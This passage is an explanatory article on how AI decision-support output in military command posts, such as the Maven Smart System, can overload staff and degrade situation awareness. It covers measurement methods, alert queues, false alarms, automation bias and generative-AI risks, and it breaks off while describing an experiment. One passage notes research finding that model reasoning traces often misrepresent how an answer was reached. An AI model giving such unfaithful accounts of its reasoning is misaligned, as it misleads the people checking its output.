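# Information overload and loss of situation awareness in AI-supported command and control

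## Command posts, AI output and situation awareness

Command and control (C2) means the people, procedures and systems through which a commander understands a situation and directs forces or responders. Staff do most of this work in a command post or control room, where they gather reports, interpret them and turn decisions into orders. Over the past decade armed forces have brought artificial intelligence (AI) software into these rooms to find vehicles in drone video, combine readings from different sensors, raise alerts, summarise documents and propose plans. Such software is called an AI decision-support system when it leaves the decision to a person.

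Such software can produce material faster than people can examine it, so a staff that receives more information may end up knowing less. Situation awareness (SA) is a person's grasp of what is going on and what will happen next. Information overload occurs when information arrives faster than a person or crew can process it. Researchers have argued for decades about how to measure SA, and some doubt that the term explains anything, so the interpretation of each study's findings depends largely on what it measured.

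### One report, from sensor to commander

In a hypothetical case, a drone's camera picks up six vehicles leaving a wood and driving towards a river. In a command post without AI, an analyst watching the video has to notice the vehicles, decide what they are, and write a report. The operations officer, who runs the current fight, plots the report on a map and checks which friendly units are close and which weapons could reach the spot. The commander gets a briefing of perhaps a minute, with one or two courses of action (COAs, meaning candidate plans) to choose from. Everyone along this chain has to discard most of the information they receive, because the commander cannot watch six hours of video.

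AI adds output at every step. A computer-vision model marks each vehicle as a detection before the analyst has spotted it. Fusion software combines the detection with a radar contact and an intercepted radio signal into a fused track, which the operations officer sees as one moving symbol. An alert goes off when the track nears the river. A language model condenses the afternoon's reports into a paragraph, and a planning tool offers the commander four courses of action where the staff would have had time for two. Each of these products saves somebody work, but it also gives the recipient one more thing to read and decide how far to believe.

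### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System (MSS), which the American firm Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense, does much of this in one program. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a user looking at a map while computer-vision models scan live satellite and drone feeds. A yellow box appears round each potential target. The user can select a boxed object, see which strike assets are in the area, and compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. An algorithm ranks the assets. The user can then order the strike and watch its effects without leaving the program. Human analysts remain responsible for checking the models' labels.

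The version of that map at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to the journalist Katrina Manson, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly. Large language models add text to this. Analysts can ask questions in ordinary English and upload documents for the software to work through. A former technology chief of the project told Manson that these models can also process thousands of detections, find patterns over time and help develop COAs. The supply of options is still speeding up. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reported on software agents meant to produce options that quickly.

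About 50,000 people used MSS in January 2026. By September, with the United States at war with Iran, the figure had passed 100,000, a Pentagon official told a conference (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Another official there credited the system with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. That rate does not show how long anyone looked at any one target. At a hearing in Washington the same month, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

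NATO's operational headquarters, Allied Command Operations, committed to MSS later, in the spring of 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). The alliance's version reached what NATO calls full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, and NATO's security board has cleared it for the classified network. By the end of November everyone in Allied Command Operations could use it, though the colonel in charge of the roll-out complained to Forces News, in *Melting the frozen middle* (2026), that some of his peers would rather stick with PowerPoint. Vice Admiral James Morley, deputy commander of one of the headquarters due to receive it, had told Janes (2026) in March that "we are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us". The June milestone does not settle what the system can do for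 NATO. NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) reports that the system met its requirements and went through several exercises, but gives no measurement of what its users knew.

### Too much to watch before AI

Analysts had more material than they could review well before this AI software arrived. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite firm, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the firm's imagery. Taken literally, that means it would take about 31,000 analysts to keep up with one company's satellites, and the Pentagon's own drones and satellites collect far more. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed round the clock and nobody looked at the footage.

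Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, recalled that assembling the data took 97 per cent of the time and analysing it took 3 per cent. The figure is rough and Cukor is not a neutral source, but other accounts point the same way. Analysts used to carry printouts between terminals that could not exchange data, and the Pentagon's AI chief says that MSS has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems, as Croxton reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). The director of NATO's Maven task force also complained at a conference in Brussels that "we're drowning with data", according to AFCEA (2026), a military communications association.

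The fair comparison for an AI-supported staff is a staff that never saw most of its own material, not an imaginary one that read everything. On that comparison, the case for such systems looks strong. Nobody can be aware of vehicles in footage that nobody watches, and advocates can also cite an exercise series in which about 20 people matched a targeting cell of more than two thousand.

The 85-year figure does not show that people further down the chain will cope. Even if software could safely discard 99.9 per cent of Maxar's imagery, the rest would keep 31 analysts busy all day, and a much smaller number of operations officers would have to deal with whatever those analysts passed on.

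### Three levels of situation awareness

The most widely used account of SA comes from the American engineer Mica Endsley. Her *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995) sets out the full model, which has three levels. The six vehicles by the river can illustrate all three.

Level 1 is perception. The operations officer sees that six vehicles have left the wood, where they are, and which way they are heading.

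Level 2 is comprehension. Two of the vehicles carry bridging equipment, the only bridge nearby is down, and a friendly battalion is resting on the far bank. The officer puts these facts together and understands that the enemy is preparing a crossing rather than making a supply run.

Level 3 is projection. The enemy could have a bridge in place in three hours, so the battalion has to move or get help before then.

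An officer can succeed at one level of situation awareness and fail at the next. For example, the officer may correctly read all six symbols on the map but never connect them with the broken bridge. The picture also becomes outdated once someone acts on it or the vehicles turn round, and the officer then has to begin again with perception.

According to Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, good SA under the model means knowing what the task requires and using that to look ahead, rather than knowing everything about a situation. This matters for AI output because a display can add a hundred true facts without improving SA. Experts do well partly because they know which facts to ignore, though this habit sometimes leads to mistakes. For example, an air traffic controller may overlook an aircraft's real type because the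 paper strip for that flight lists a different one. Endsley named attention and working memory as critical limits on everyone's SA, including experts', and a larger volume of messages takes up more of both.

### Overload and workload

In *Dealing with information overload*, Arnold, Goldschmitt and Rigotti (2023) reviewed 87 studies, field reports and conceptual papers on overload at work and found no single accepted definition. The scientific definitions do share an inverted U-shaped relationship, in which decisions tend to be better with more information up to a certain amount and worse beyond it.

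For command posts, defining overload by rate is more useful than defining it by amount, because the enemy's actions partly determine how much time is available. Suppose an analyst can check 40 detections an hour and 60 arrive. After six hours the backlog is 120, so a new detection of a river crossing will wait three hours, and the crossing will be over before the analyst checks it. This can happen even if the analyst is as quick and careful at the end of the shift as at the beginning. The backlog does not prove that anyone's SA has suffered, since the unchecked detections may all be duplicates of checked ones. A study therefore has to measure the effect of overload on SA separately.

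Workload is the share of a person's mental capacity that a task takes up, and it is distinct from situation awareness. A controller handling many aircraft may be working at full capacity and still know where each one is going. A night-shift operator whose video feed froze an hour ago, without anyone noticing, has almost nothing to do and no idea what is happening outside. Poor awareness can even keep workload low, because someone who has missed a threat does no work to deal with it.

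Situation awareness (SA) and workload are not independent. A central thesis of *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit*, a study of airline crews, is that gaining and maintaining SA takes active attention and inference, and is therefore part of the crew's workload. If workload falls after a new tool arrives, a workload score alone cannot show whether the tool took over drudgery or people stopped doing the thinking that kept them informed.

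### How researchers measure them

The most direct way to find out what people know is to ask them questions whose answers the experimenter already has. The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) does this in a simulator. At a random moment the simulation stops, the displays go blank, and participants answer questions such as how many vehicles are east of the wood, which unit those vehicles threaten, and where they will be in ten minutes. The score is the share of correct answers, and the questions can cover all three levels of situation awareness.

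Real-time probes question operators without pausing the task. In the best-known version, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), a signal tells operators that a question is waiting. They accept it when they have a quiet moment, and the score is the time they take to answer correctly. According to meta-analyses that Green and colleagues cite, SAGAT and SPAM are both reliable and predict performance about equally well.

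SAGAT and SPAM both interrupt the work and take a lot of preparation. Researchers have to establish, usually by interviewing experts, what a given role needs to know at each level. They also have to know the correct answer at the moment they ask a question, which is hard when a field exercise runs freely. SAGAT tests what operators remember, so an officer who knows exactly where to look something up gets no credit for it. SPAM can give that credit, but because operators choose when to take the questions, it tends to measure their awareness when their workload is lowest, which is a drawback in a study of overload.

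Self-ratings are far cheaper: after the mission, people fill in a form. The most popular one, SART (the Situation Awareness Rating Technique), asks about understanding (U), the demand on the person's attention (D) and the supply of attention they had to give (S). The usual score is

SA = U − (D − S).

Suppose two officers both rate their understanding at 5 and their supply of attention at 4. The first had a hectic shift and rates demand at 6, while the second had a calm shift and rates it at 3. The first officer's SART score is 3 and the second's is 6, even though they reported the same understanding. This supports the long-standing criticism that SART largely measures workload. A tool that makes the job easier will raise the score even if nobody learns anything new from it.

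MARS (the Mission Awareness Rating Scale), developed for infantry missions, avoids that fault by asking people to rate themselves on each of Endsley's levels. In the meta-analyses that Green and colleagues report, however, MARS did not predict mission performance at all, and SART predicted it only weakly. SART also did not predict how people scored on objective questions.

Self-rated SA differs from probed SA partly because officers may not know what they have missed. An officer who missed the two bridging vehicles, for example, will report a clear picture in good faith. Another who has noticed how much remains uncertain may give a modest rating and then answer every probe correctly. Memory also interferes, since people usually fill in the form after the mission, when they have some idea how it went. Self-rated SA is probably best read as a measure of confidence, which is useful because confident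 commanders act, but it cannot replace a probe.

Some experiments use both SAGAT and SART. Pei, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Factors Affecting the Situational Awareness of Armored Vehicle Occupants*, put 30 people in a simulated armoured vehicle, paused the drive at random points to ask SAGAT questions, and had them complete SART afterwards. Skilled operators scored better than beginners on both measures, but the differences were not statistically significant, so the results are only weak evidence that the two measures agree.

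Surveys make up the bulk of SA measurement in US operational tests, the final trials before a system goes into service, and Green and colleagues consider them inadequate. If a system is meant to improve SA, as most C2 systems are, they want objective measures and a comparison with the system it replaces. They also suggest an alternative that nobody has yet validated. Commanders already issue lists of the facts they most need, known as essential elements of information. Testers could record how many of these a staff reported, how many it got right, and how long the reports took. This would suit a command post well, since the staff would produce the data during its normal work.

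The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is the standard measure of workload. People rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well they think they did. Researchers average the ratings, sometimes after weighting the scales by importance. Like SART, it is usually given after the task, and a single score for a two-hour session can hide a ten-minute peak in workload. It also does not measure how accurately the person understood the situation.

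### Does the concept explain anything?

Some researchers think the whole vocabulary is a mistake, mainly because "situation awareness" merely renames good performance and "loss of situation awareness" merely renames error. Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness*, accepted the term as a description but warned that it becomes circular when used as a cause. The crew's mistake is explained by their loss of situation awareness, but the evidence for that loss is the mistake itself. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, extended the criticism to other "folk models", using the related idea of complacency as their example. They argued that such models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea down into measurable parts, and that no evidence could refute them. They wanted researchers to study what people observably do rather than guess at states of mind.

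Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, added a moral objection. After an accident, anyone can list available facts that the crew did not have in mind. Calling this gap a loss of SA only means that we know more now than the crew did then, yet courts and coroners treat it as a failing. One of Dekker's cases is a friendly-fire bombing that killed three British soldiers in Afghanistan in 2007. The coroner found that the American aircrew had lost situational awareness and were looking at the wrong village, but the first part of that finding seems to add nothing to the second.

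Endsley rejects these criticisms. In a debate that Carsten and Vanderhaegen (2015) introduced in *Situation awareness*, she argued that SA is a distinct construct with a theory behind it, that it helps designers identify what is wrong with a system, and that using it does not imply blaming the operator. In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, Endsley (2015) reviewed the published criticisms of the model and attributed them to misreadings.

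The best support for her side comes from the measures. A SAGAT score is recorded before anyone knows how the mission will end, and it may not match the result, because people with good SA sometimes fail and people with poor SA sometimes succeed by luck. Green and colleagues therefore describe the link between SA and performance as probabilistic, and warn against inferring SA from performance alone. Since the two can differ, SA is not just another word for performance, which answers the charge of circularity, at least for experiments that use probes.

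This defence does not answer every objection. Someone has to decide in advance which facts the probes will cover, and the critics Sarter and Woods, whom Carsten and Vanderhaegen quote, thought it futile to look for the most important contents of SA because what matters depends on context. Strictly, a low score means only that the person did not know the answers to these questions. The defence also does not help with accident reports, because nobody paused the action to question the crew. An investigator who writes that a crew lost SA is usually inferring this from the accident, and the finding is only as reliable as the evidence about what was on the screens, when it appeared, and what the crew did next.

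## How too much machine output degrades awareness

Overload, like loss of situation awareness (SA), can be a circular explanation if the only evidence that a staff had too much to read is that it made a bad decision. Researchers can avoid this by explaining step by step how more output reduces awareness, and by stating which observations would count against those steps.

Too much machine output could degrade awareness in at least five ways. Alerts may wait so long to be read that they are out of date. So many may be false that people stop opening them. Operators may miss a change on the screen because their attention is elsewhere. They may see every fact but never combine them, or they may hand the work to the machine and stop following the situation themselves. The remedy depends on which of these is happening, since a second operator would shorten a backlog but would not make the alerts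 more accurate.

There is less evidence than one might expect that overload lowers SA. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, a draft chapter, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan wrote that the effect had been "elusive" when researchers tried to measure SA objectively. But they cite a missile-control simulation in which performance and SA both fell when operators supervised 16 missiles rather than 8 or 12.

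### Backlog

An analyst who can check 40 detections an hour will fall behind if 60 arrive. Long waits also build up when the analyst is fast enough on average, because detections arrive unevenly. Five may come within a minute and none in the next five minutes, and the analyst cannot use the idle time to work ahead.

The simplest model of this has one operator who handles μ alerts an hour on average, while λ alerts an hour arrive at random. The mean time from an alert's arrival to the moment the operator finishes with it is

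W = 1/(μ − λ).

Suppose an operator can handle 60 alerts an hour, or one a minute. If 50 arrive each hour, an alert takes an average of 6 minutes from arrival to the end of handling, and 5 of those minutes are spent waiting. If 57 arrive, the average is 20 minutes. At 59 it is an hour, and above 60 the backlog grows without limit. Going from 50 alerts an hour to 57 adds 14 per cent to the volume but more than triples the delay. A column of vehicles moving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 3 kilometres in 6 minutes and 10 kilometres in 20.

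Awareness suffers first at level 1, perception, because the operator is reading an old position. Level 3, projection, then suffers too, because a forecast that starts from the wrong position will usually be wrong. A clear time stamp helps, since an operator who knows that a sighting is 20 minutes old can at least work out how far the vehicles might have gone.

The model assumes that alerts arrive independently at a steady average rate, that most take little time and a few take a lot (an exponential distribution), and that a single operator handles them strictly in order, never gives up on one and never tires. It also gives only long-run averages. If the queue starts empty and 57 alerts arrive an hour, the mean delay takes roughly a day to approach 20 minutes, so an operator on an eight-hour shift would see shorter waits than the formula gives. Real alerts probably cause longer waits, because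 they come in bursts when one attack sets off many sensors at once. Conklin, Gao and North (2026) point out in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, a proposal for managing cyber alerts aboard submarines, that an enemy may also add to the volume on purpose.

The least realistic assumption is that the operator never tires. *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (2019), a survey of queues in which the server's speed depends on how hard it has been working, gives human operators as an example because their efficiency varies with arousal and fatigue. Gupta and Srivastava (2022), in *Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues*, built this into a model in which the operator can skip a task, do it normally, do it carefully or, in some cases, rest. Careful work earns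 a higher reward but takes longer and tires the operator faster. The operator works fastest under moderate strain and more slowly when bored or overwhelmed. Each waiting task incurs a penalty that grows with time.

Gupta and Srivastava found that the best policy for this imaginary operator was to work more carefully at some times than at others, depending on the length of the queue and the operator's state. Under certain conditions, the best level of care changed at specific queue lengths. The numbers in the model are assumptions rather than measurements of real people, but the result suggests that someone who skims when the queue is long may be doing the best that anyone could. Gupta and Srivastava would prefer that the system's designer keep the arrival rate low enough that skipping is never the best option.

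The simple queue formula above includes only one of the ways people respond to overload, which is putting items off. *Invisible Trade-offs and Visible Consequences* (Hollnagel, 2019) describes several others, in a list that goes back to work J. G. Miller published in 1960. People scan everything superficially, or look only at some kinds of input. They sort items into fewer categories, until perhaps only "important" and "unimportant" remain. They also drop items, pass them to a colleague or a machine, and as a last resort walk away or deny that there is a problem.

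These habits keep the queue short by dropping information, so an operator with too much input may end up with too little, as Hollnagel points out. People then fill the gaps with what usually happens or with what the thing looks like. An operations officer who glances at six vehicles in a column may decide that they are on a supply run, because columns usually are. The queue then looks normal, but the officer's awareness has suffered at level 2, comprehension.

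A command post could use its own logs to check the backlog account. If staff open alerts within seconds of arrival and still answer SA questions wrongly, delay is not the cause. Alerts that wait an hour without making the answers less accurate probably contained nothing new. The formula also predicts that delay will rise steeply as alert volume nears the operator's limit, but hardly at all far below it. A rise in proportion to volume would be evidence against the formula, although the curve will also be flatter if operators skip alerts when busy.

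### False alarms

Suppose that a detector examines 10,000 objects in a day's imagery, of which 20 are real threats. It catches 95 per cent of the threats and wrongly marks 2 per cent of the harmless objects. The staff then receives

- 0.95 × 20 = 19 alerts about real threats, and
- 0.02 × 9,980 ≈ 200 alerts about harmless objects.

Of about 219 alerts, 19 are real, which is 9 per cent. The detector has nevertheless classified 98 per cent of the objects correctly. (A detector that never raised an alert would be right about 99.8 per cent of them, so overall accuracy is a poor guide here.)

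Catching more threats hardly changes the proportion of alerts that are real. With a detection rate of 99 per cent, it would still be 9 per cent. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to drop from 2 per cent to about 0.19 per cent. Threats are rare (they have a low base rate), so even a small error rate applies to a very large number of harmless objects. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* makes the same argument about cars, where collisions are so rare that most warnings from a good sensor will be false.

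At one alert a minute, our operator needs 3 hours and 39 minutes to open all 219 alerts and finds a real threat about every eleven and a half minutes. The chance of finding no threats in ten alerts in a row is about 40 per cent. Each alert has a 9 per cent chance of being a real threat, so leaving one unopened is reasonable if the operator has something more useful to do with that minute.

An operator who dismisses all 219 alerts is right 200 times but misses all 19 threats that the detector found, which can be disastrous. If one of those threats could destroy a battalion, a 9 per cent chance that an alert is real justifies spending a minute checking it, but an operator cannot learn this from a run of false alerts. The proportion of real alerts also changes with the situation. On the day of an attack, there may be 500 threats among the 10,000 objects instead of 20. The same detector, with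 the same error rates, then gives 475 real alerts and 190 false ones, so 71 per cent are real. The alerts look the same as they did the day before, so an operator who has learned to ignore them on quiet days is now wrong most of the time and can find that out only by opening them.

This learned neglect is called alert fatigue or, in an older term, "cry wolf." Conklin and colleagues describe how it could develop on a submarine, where a fire control technician also watches a display for a network of nearly a thousand nodes. The display lists a hidden intrusion alongside an outdated printer and a nearly full disk. The crew can fix some faults, but others have to wait for a depot, and some came with the system and will never clear. The technician learns to tune out the display. The crew is also busiest in shallow, crowded water, where an intrusion would do the most harm.

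This scenario is hypothetical, but Conklin and colleagues support it with figures from elsewhere. A survey by the security company Vectra AI found that teams in security operations centres, which monitor organisations' computer networks, receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, cannot act on 67 per cent of them, and consider 83 per cent false. In hospitals, studies have found that between 85 and 99.4 per cent of alarms are invalid, and nurses respond measurably more slowly to real events as a result. Security analysts describe the problem as burnout. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) talked to analysts for *99% False Positives* and recommend alarms whose meaning an analyst can see, rather than simply fewer alarms.

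Analysts who have learned what harmless alarms look like can be quite accurate without being able to explain their decisions. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed twelve employees of a security operations centre real alarms from their own workplace. The employees correctly judged which alarms meant trouble in 83 per cent of cases, but rarely gave a correct justification. This suggests that analysts can reach the right answer without level 2 understanding, which could lead to mistakes when an attack resembles a familiar fault. Twelve people are a small sample, though, and analysts may explain themselves badly for reasons unrelated to overload.

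False alarms can make an alarm system worse than no alarm. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a paper on cockpit displays, cites a finding by Sorkin and Woods that a person with an alarm may do better than a person alone only when the false-alarm rate is fairly low. Designers could reduce false alarms by raising the alert threshold, but the system would then miss more threats, and designers usually worry more about missed threats than about false alarms.

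False alerts harm situation awareness mainly at level 1, perception, because the operator never looks at the evidence. An experimenter could separate their effect from that of volume by keeping the number of alerts at 219 and changing how many are real. If people neglected the alerts just as much when most were real, the false ones would not be the cause.

### Attention

People can also fail to notice a change that is in plain view, which is called change blindness. A change normally produces a flicker or movement that draws the eye, but on a busy map many things move at once, and an operator who is looking away when the change happens doesn't see the movement. The operator then has to notice the change by comparing the map with their memory of it.

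In *Detection of icon appearance and disappearance on a digital situation awareness display*, participants watched a military map for icons that appeared or vanished. They noticed a change 79.6 per cent of the time when it happened alone and 69.3 per cent of the time when two others accompanied it. When three changes happened together, they caught all three only 37 per cent of the time. If they had noticed each change independently at the 79.6 per cent rate for lone changes, they would have caught all three about 50 per cent of the time. Participants were also worse at noticing disappearances than appearances, which is a problem when a lost track may mean an enemy has taken cover.

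An operator can look in the right place and still miss a change. *Supporting dynamic change detection* (2016) describes an experiment in which 51 students at Université Laval defended a simulated frigate. They classified aircraft by threat, worked out how soon each could hit the ship, fired missiles, and watched for aircraft that turned hostile, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Each student faced 128 of these critical changes. Half the students also had a table beside the radar that logged every change, so they could find any they had missed.

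Students with a table that logged changes to aircraft missed 14.9 per cent of the critical changes, and students without it missed 13.2 per cent, a difference that chance could explain. But those with the table more often looked at a changed aircraft, or at its entry in the table, and still did nothing. They rated the task as more mentally demanding (7.2 against 6.3 out of 10), and hostile aircraft hit their ship more often. They spent only 2.4 per cent of their viewing time on the table. In a second experiment, where spotting changes was the only task, the table did help.

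Because the experimenters assigned the table at random, it is reasonable to attribute the extra failures to it. They inferred from workload ratings and eye movements that the table used up the students' spare attention. They also counted a change as undetected when nobody acted on the aircraft within 15 seconds, so some students may have noticed the change but been too busy to respond. Still, the table's information was accurate and relevant, and students who had other work to do did worse with it than without it.

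Attentional tunnelling occurs when someone concentrates on one thing for too long and stops checking everything else. Stress makes this more likely. An officer absorbed in a river crossing may not look at the eastern half of the map for 15 minutes, and nobody else in the room will notice a problem, because the officer is clearly working hard. Fast machine output can make this worse by steadily supplying new material about whatever the officer is already focused on.

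Frequent alerts cause the opposite problem, constant interruption. After each one, the operator has to remember what the previous task was and how far it had got. Even a few extra seconds per alert matter when the operator is near the limit. Suppose each alert takes a minute and resuming the previous task adds 10 seconds. The operator can then handle 51.4 alerts an hour instead of 60, and if 50 arrive, the mean delay in the queueing formula rises from 6 minutes to 42. The interrupted task also suffers, and it may well have been the thinking needed for levels 2 and 3.

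Missed changes and attentional tunnelling impair level 1 situation awareness (SA), the perception of what is in the environment. Eye tracking combined with SA questions could show whether attention is responsible. This explanation would be doubtful if people missed just as many changes on a quiet map with a single task, or if officers who never looked at the east of the map could still say what was there.

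### Integration

The National Research Council's *Tactical Display for Soldiers* (1997) lists "nonintegrated data" separately from information overload among the battlefield threats to situation awareness. The two problems differ because people may fail to integrate even a small amount of information, but more output makes integration harder.

In the river-crossing example, drone video might show the bridging equipment, yesterday's engineer report might mention the broken bridge, and the system that tracks friendly units would give the battalion's position. An officer can know all three facts without ever having them in mind together. According to research that Conklin and colleagues cite, people can hold only about four items in working memory when they cannot rehearse them.

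The number of possible combinations also grows faster than the number of facts. Ten facts form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. Nobody works through every pair. Experienced officers recognise a pattern and look for the missing pieces, so a good one who saw bridging equipment would check the bridges. This works best for patterns they have met before. Conklin and colleagues give a cyber defence example in which an intruder slowly sets off a series of medium-priority alerts in different parts of a network. Each alert is unremarkable, and the operator may deal with the first long before the last arrives.

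People may also combine facts into the wrong picture and stick to it. When the nuclear plant at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began to lose cooling water in 1979, hundreds of alarms went off in a short time. According to Cummings and colleagues, the operators coped by settling on several wrong hypotheses and ignoring some evidence that did not fit. They also had no instrument that showed that a valve had stuck open or how much water covered the core, so they might have misread the situation even with fewer alarms.

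Software can combine some of the information, but it may leave out details that users need. Cummings and colleagues describe early results from two displays for assigning missiles to missions. Military users agreed that a display full of detail made too much work. The other display was graphical and simpler, with a search algorithm that narrowed the choices, but users felt it left out detail they needed to understand the problem completely. These results were users' opinions, not scores, but the dilemma is real because the facts a fused display leaves out are often the ones an officer needs to notice that the fusion is wrong.

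When people fail to combine individual facts into an overall picture, their comprehension of the situation (level 2) suffers directly, and their ability to project what will happen next (level 3) suffers as a result. They should still be able to answer questions about individual facts but do worse on questions about what those facts mean, and this gap should widen as machine output grows. If people misunderstand the situation only when they have also missed an underlying fact, then failures of attention are enough to explain the misunderstanding.

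### Delegation

When there is too much input, it is often sensible to let a machine handle some of it. An officer who no longer plots reports by hand has more time to think about the crossing, and Cummings and colleagues cite an experiment in which automation that adapted to the situation improved SA. The danger is that busy people stop checking the machine's output because they don't have time.

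Automation bias means accepting a machine's output, or the absence of output, without adequate checking. Staff who treat every alert from the detector described above as a confirmed threat will act against some of the 200 harmless objects. If they look only where the detector has drawn a box, they will never find the twentieth threat, which the detector missed. This second error is harder to catch because there is no output to question.

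Conklin and colleagues expect chronic overload to push operators either to abandon the display or to approve whatever appears on it. The research they cite suggests that false alarms lead to neglect, and that operators trust a machine too much when it is reliably right and they have other tasks. A staff could plausibly do both on the same shift, dismissing alerts from a detector that often gives false alarms while accepting tracks from a fusion system in which they have not yet caught an error.

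People can lose SA and readiness to take over when a machine does the work. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem. People learn much of what they know about a situation by working on it. An analyst who approves software's write-ups of sightings in a valley may not know the valley as well as one who writes up every sighting. *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit* quotes a pilot on the older cockpits: "the workload was high but you were always aware of what's going on". Automated cockpits gave the crew less to do by hand but required more discipline and thought to oversee the automation. Cummings and colleagues add that too much automation erodes skills and makes diagnosing a failure and taking over slow and difficult.

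Delegating work to the machine can eliminate overload while lowering situation awareness. The operator has fewer items to read, and the workload score falls. But awareness declines at levels 2 (comprehension) and 3 (projection), because the operator no longer knows why the picture looks as it does or what would change it. This loss may go unnoticed for months if the machine keeps working.

Delegation may not reduce the load. Kale, Rohács and Rohács (2020), in *Operators' Load Monitoring and Management*, argue that automation has turned pilots and air traffic controllers from active controllers into managers of information, which lowers their task load but raises their information and communication load. They also expect the extra monitoring to make pilots lose SA, though they give little evidence for this.

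The delegation account rests on two claims, and either could be wrong. The first, about overload, is that people check the machine less as they get busier. A study in which checking held steady as workload rose would count against it. The second, about automation, is that people have less SA when they are less involved, which experimenters can test by varying how much the machine does. If people who only supervise answer SA questions as well as those who do the work, and take over as quickly when the machine fails, then the second claim is wrong and the pilot's remark is just nostalgia.

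### What generative AI may add

Conklin and colleagues discuss software that attaches a reasoning trace, a step-by-step justification, to each alert. The traces are meant to help people check the machine, but they arrive faster than anyone can read them and so add to the backlog. Reading them may not help much either, because research the paper cites finds that traces often misrepresent how the model reached its answer. The paper contains no experiment. Apart from the volume of its output, generative AI might harm SA in at least three ways, all of which remain hypotheses for command posts.

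Fluent text can hide weak evidence. An analyst can look inside a detection box and see whether it shows a lorry, but a sentence such as "enemy engineers are preparing a crossing" reads the same whether it came from clear video, half an intercepted conversation, or a guess by the language model. A summary can link to the original reports, but following the links takes the time that the summary was supposed to save. The hypothesis is that staffs who read such summaries have a worse grasp of level 2, and more confidence in it, than staffs who read the reports. There is some evidence to the contrary. Conklin and colleagues cite a long-term study in a working security operations centre, in which analysts used language models to make sense of alerts and gather context but not to reach final decisions.

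Courses of action (COAs) have become very easy to produce but still take effort to examine. Comparing every COA with every other takes one comparison for two COAs, six for four, and 190 for twenty. When officers had to draw up each COA themselves, the work limited how many they produced and taught them about the terrain, the enemy and the timings. A commander who picks from twenty finished plans might therefore know less about the chosen one than a commander who had a choice of two. This is a hypothesis about levels 2 and 3 of situation awareness, and it may be wrong, because people may learn as much from good plans as from making them. A simple experiment could refute it. Researchers would give some staffs three machine-made plans and others twelve, let each staff choose one, and then ask what the chosen plan depends on.

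Several outputs can come from one sensor and look like independent confirmation. In the earlier example, 19 of the 219 alerts are real. If a second sensor with the same error rates and entirely separate faults checks each alert, it confirms about 18 of the real threats and 4 of the 200 false ones, so an alert that both sensors report is real 82 per cent of the time. If the second report is instead a language model's summary of the first detection, and a planning tool then offers a COA against the same target, the chance that the threat is real is still 9 per cent, even though the officer has a box on the map, a paragraph and a plan that all agree.

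Circular reporting occurs when people mistake repeated reports from one source for independent evidence. Intelligence officers knew about it long before language models existed, and they train people to look for it. Counting the same detection more than once overstates the evidence for a threat, but nobody has shown that AI output makes staffs more likely to do this. It might not if each output identified the sensor behind it and staffs had time to check. An experimenter could give two staffs the same single detection, add an AI-generated summary and plan for one of them, and ask both how likely the threat is to be real. If both gave the same answer, the concern about AI output would be misplaced.

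## Experiments that vary the amount of information

Experimenters can test the effects of information overload by keeping a task the same and changing only how many reports people get about it. For example, they can give every operator the same number of targets and vary the number of reports per target. The missile simulation that Cummings and colleagues cite is a less clean test, because each extra missile brought extra work as well as extra information.

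### Hunting targets with one, five or nine reports

Researchers from the US Army Research Laboratory and several partner institutions ran such a test with 24 of the laboratory's civilian employees. Each participant worked alone with a map of 14 by 14 squares. Every 15 seconds a new target was added to a random square and stayed there, invisible, until one of four friendly units entered. Text reports gave the target's possible location, and the participant sent units to look, moving one square every 3 seconds. Each report had a 50 per cent chance of naming the right square, and otherwise named one directly beside, above or below it.

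Each round had 18 targets. Participants got one report per target in one round, five in another and nine in a third, in an order that varied between participants. All the reports on a target arrived within about 16 seconds, so participants in the nine-report round received roughly 36 a minute while also steering the units. Old reports stayed on the screen, so nobody had to memorise them. A tutorial had explained the 50 per cent rule with diagrams.

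Two reports can sometimes establish a target's exact location even when neither names it. Suppose each report can be off by at most one square, and one puts the target at C7 and another at C9. The target must be at C8, the only square within one step of both.

Most pairs of reports are less helpful. If both name C7, the chance that the target is there rises from 50 to 80 per cent. If they name C7 and C8, the target is equally likely to be at either. Someone who combined the reports perfectly would pick the right square 50 per cent of the time after one report, 62.5 per cent after two, about 98 per cent after five and 99.9 per cent after nine. (This assumes that errors are independent and equally likely in all four directions, and that the target is not at the edge of the map.)

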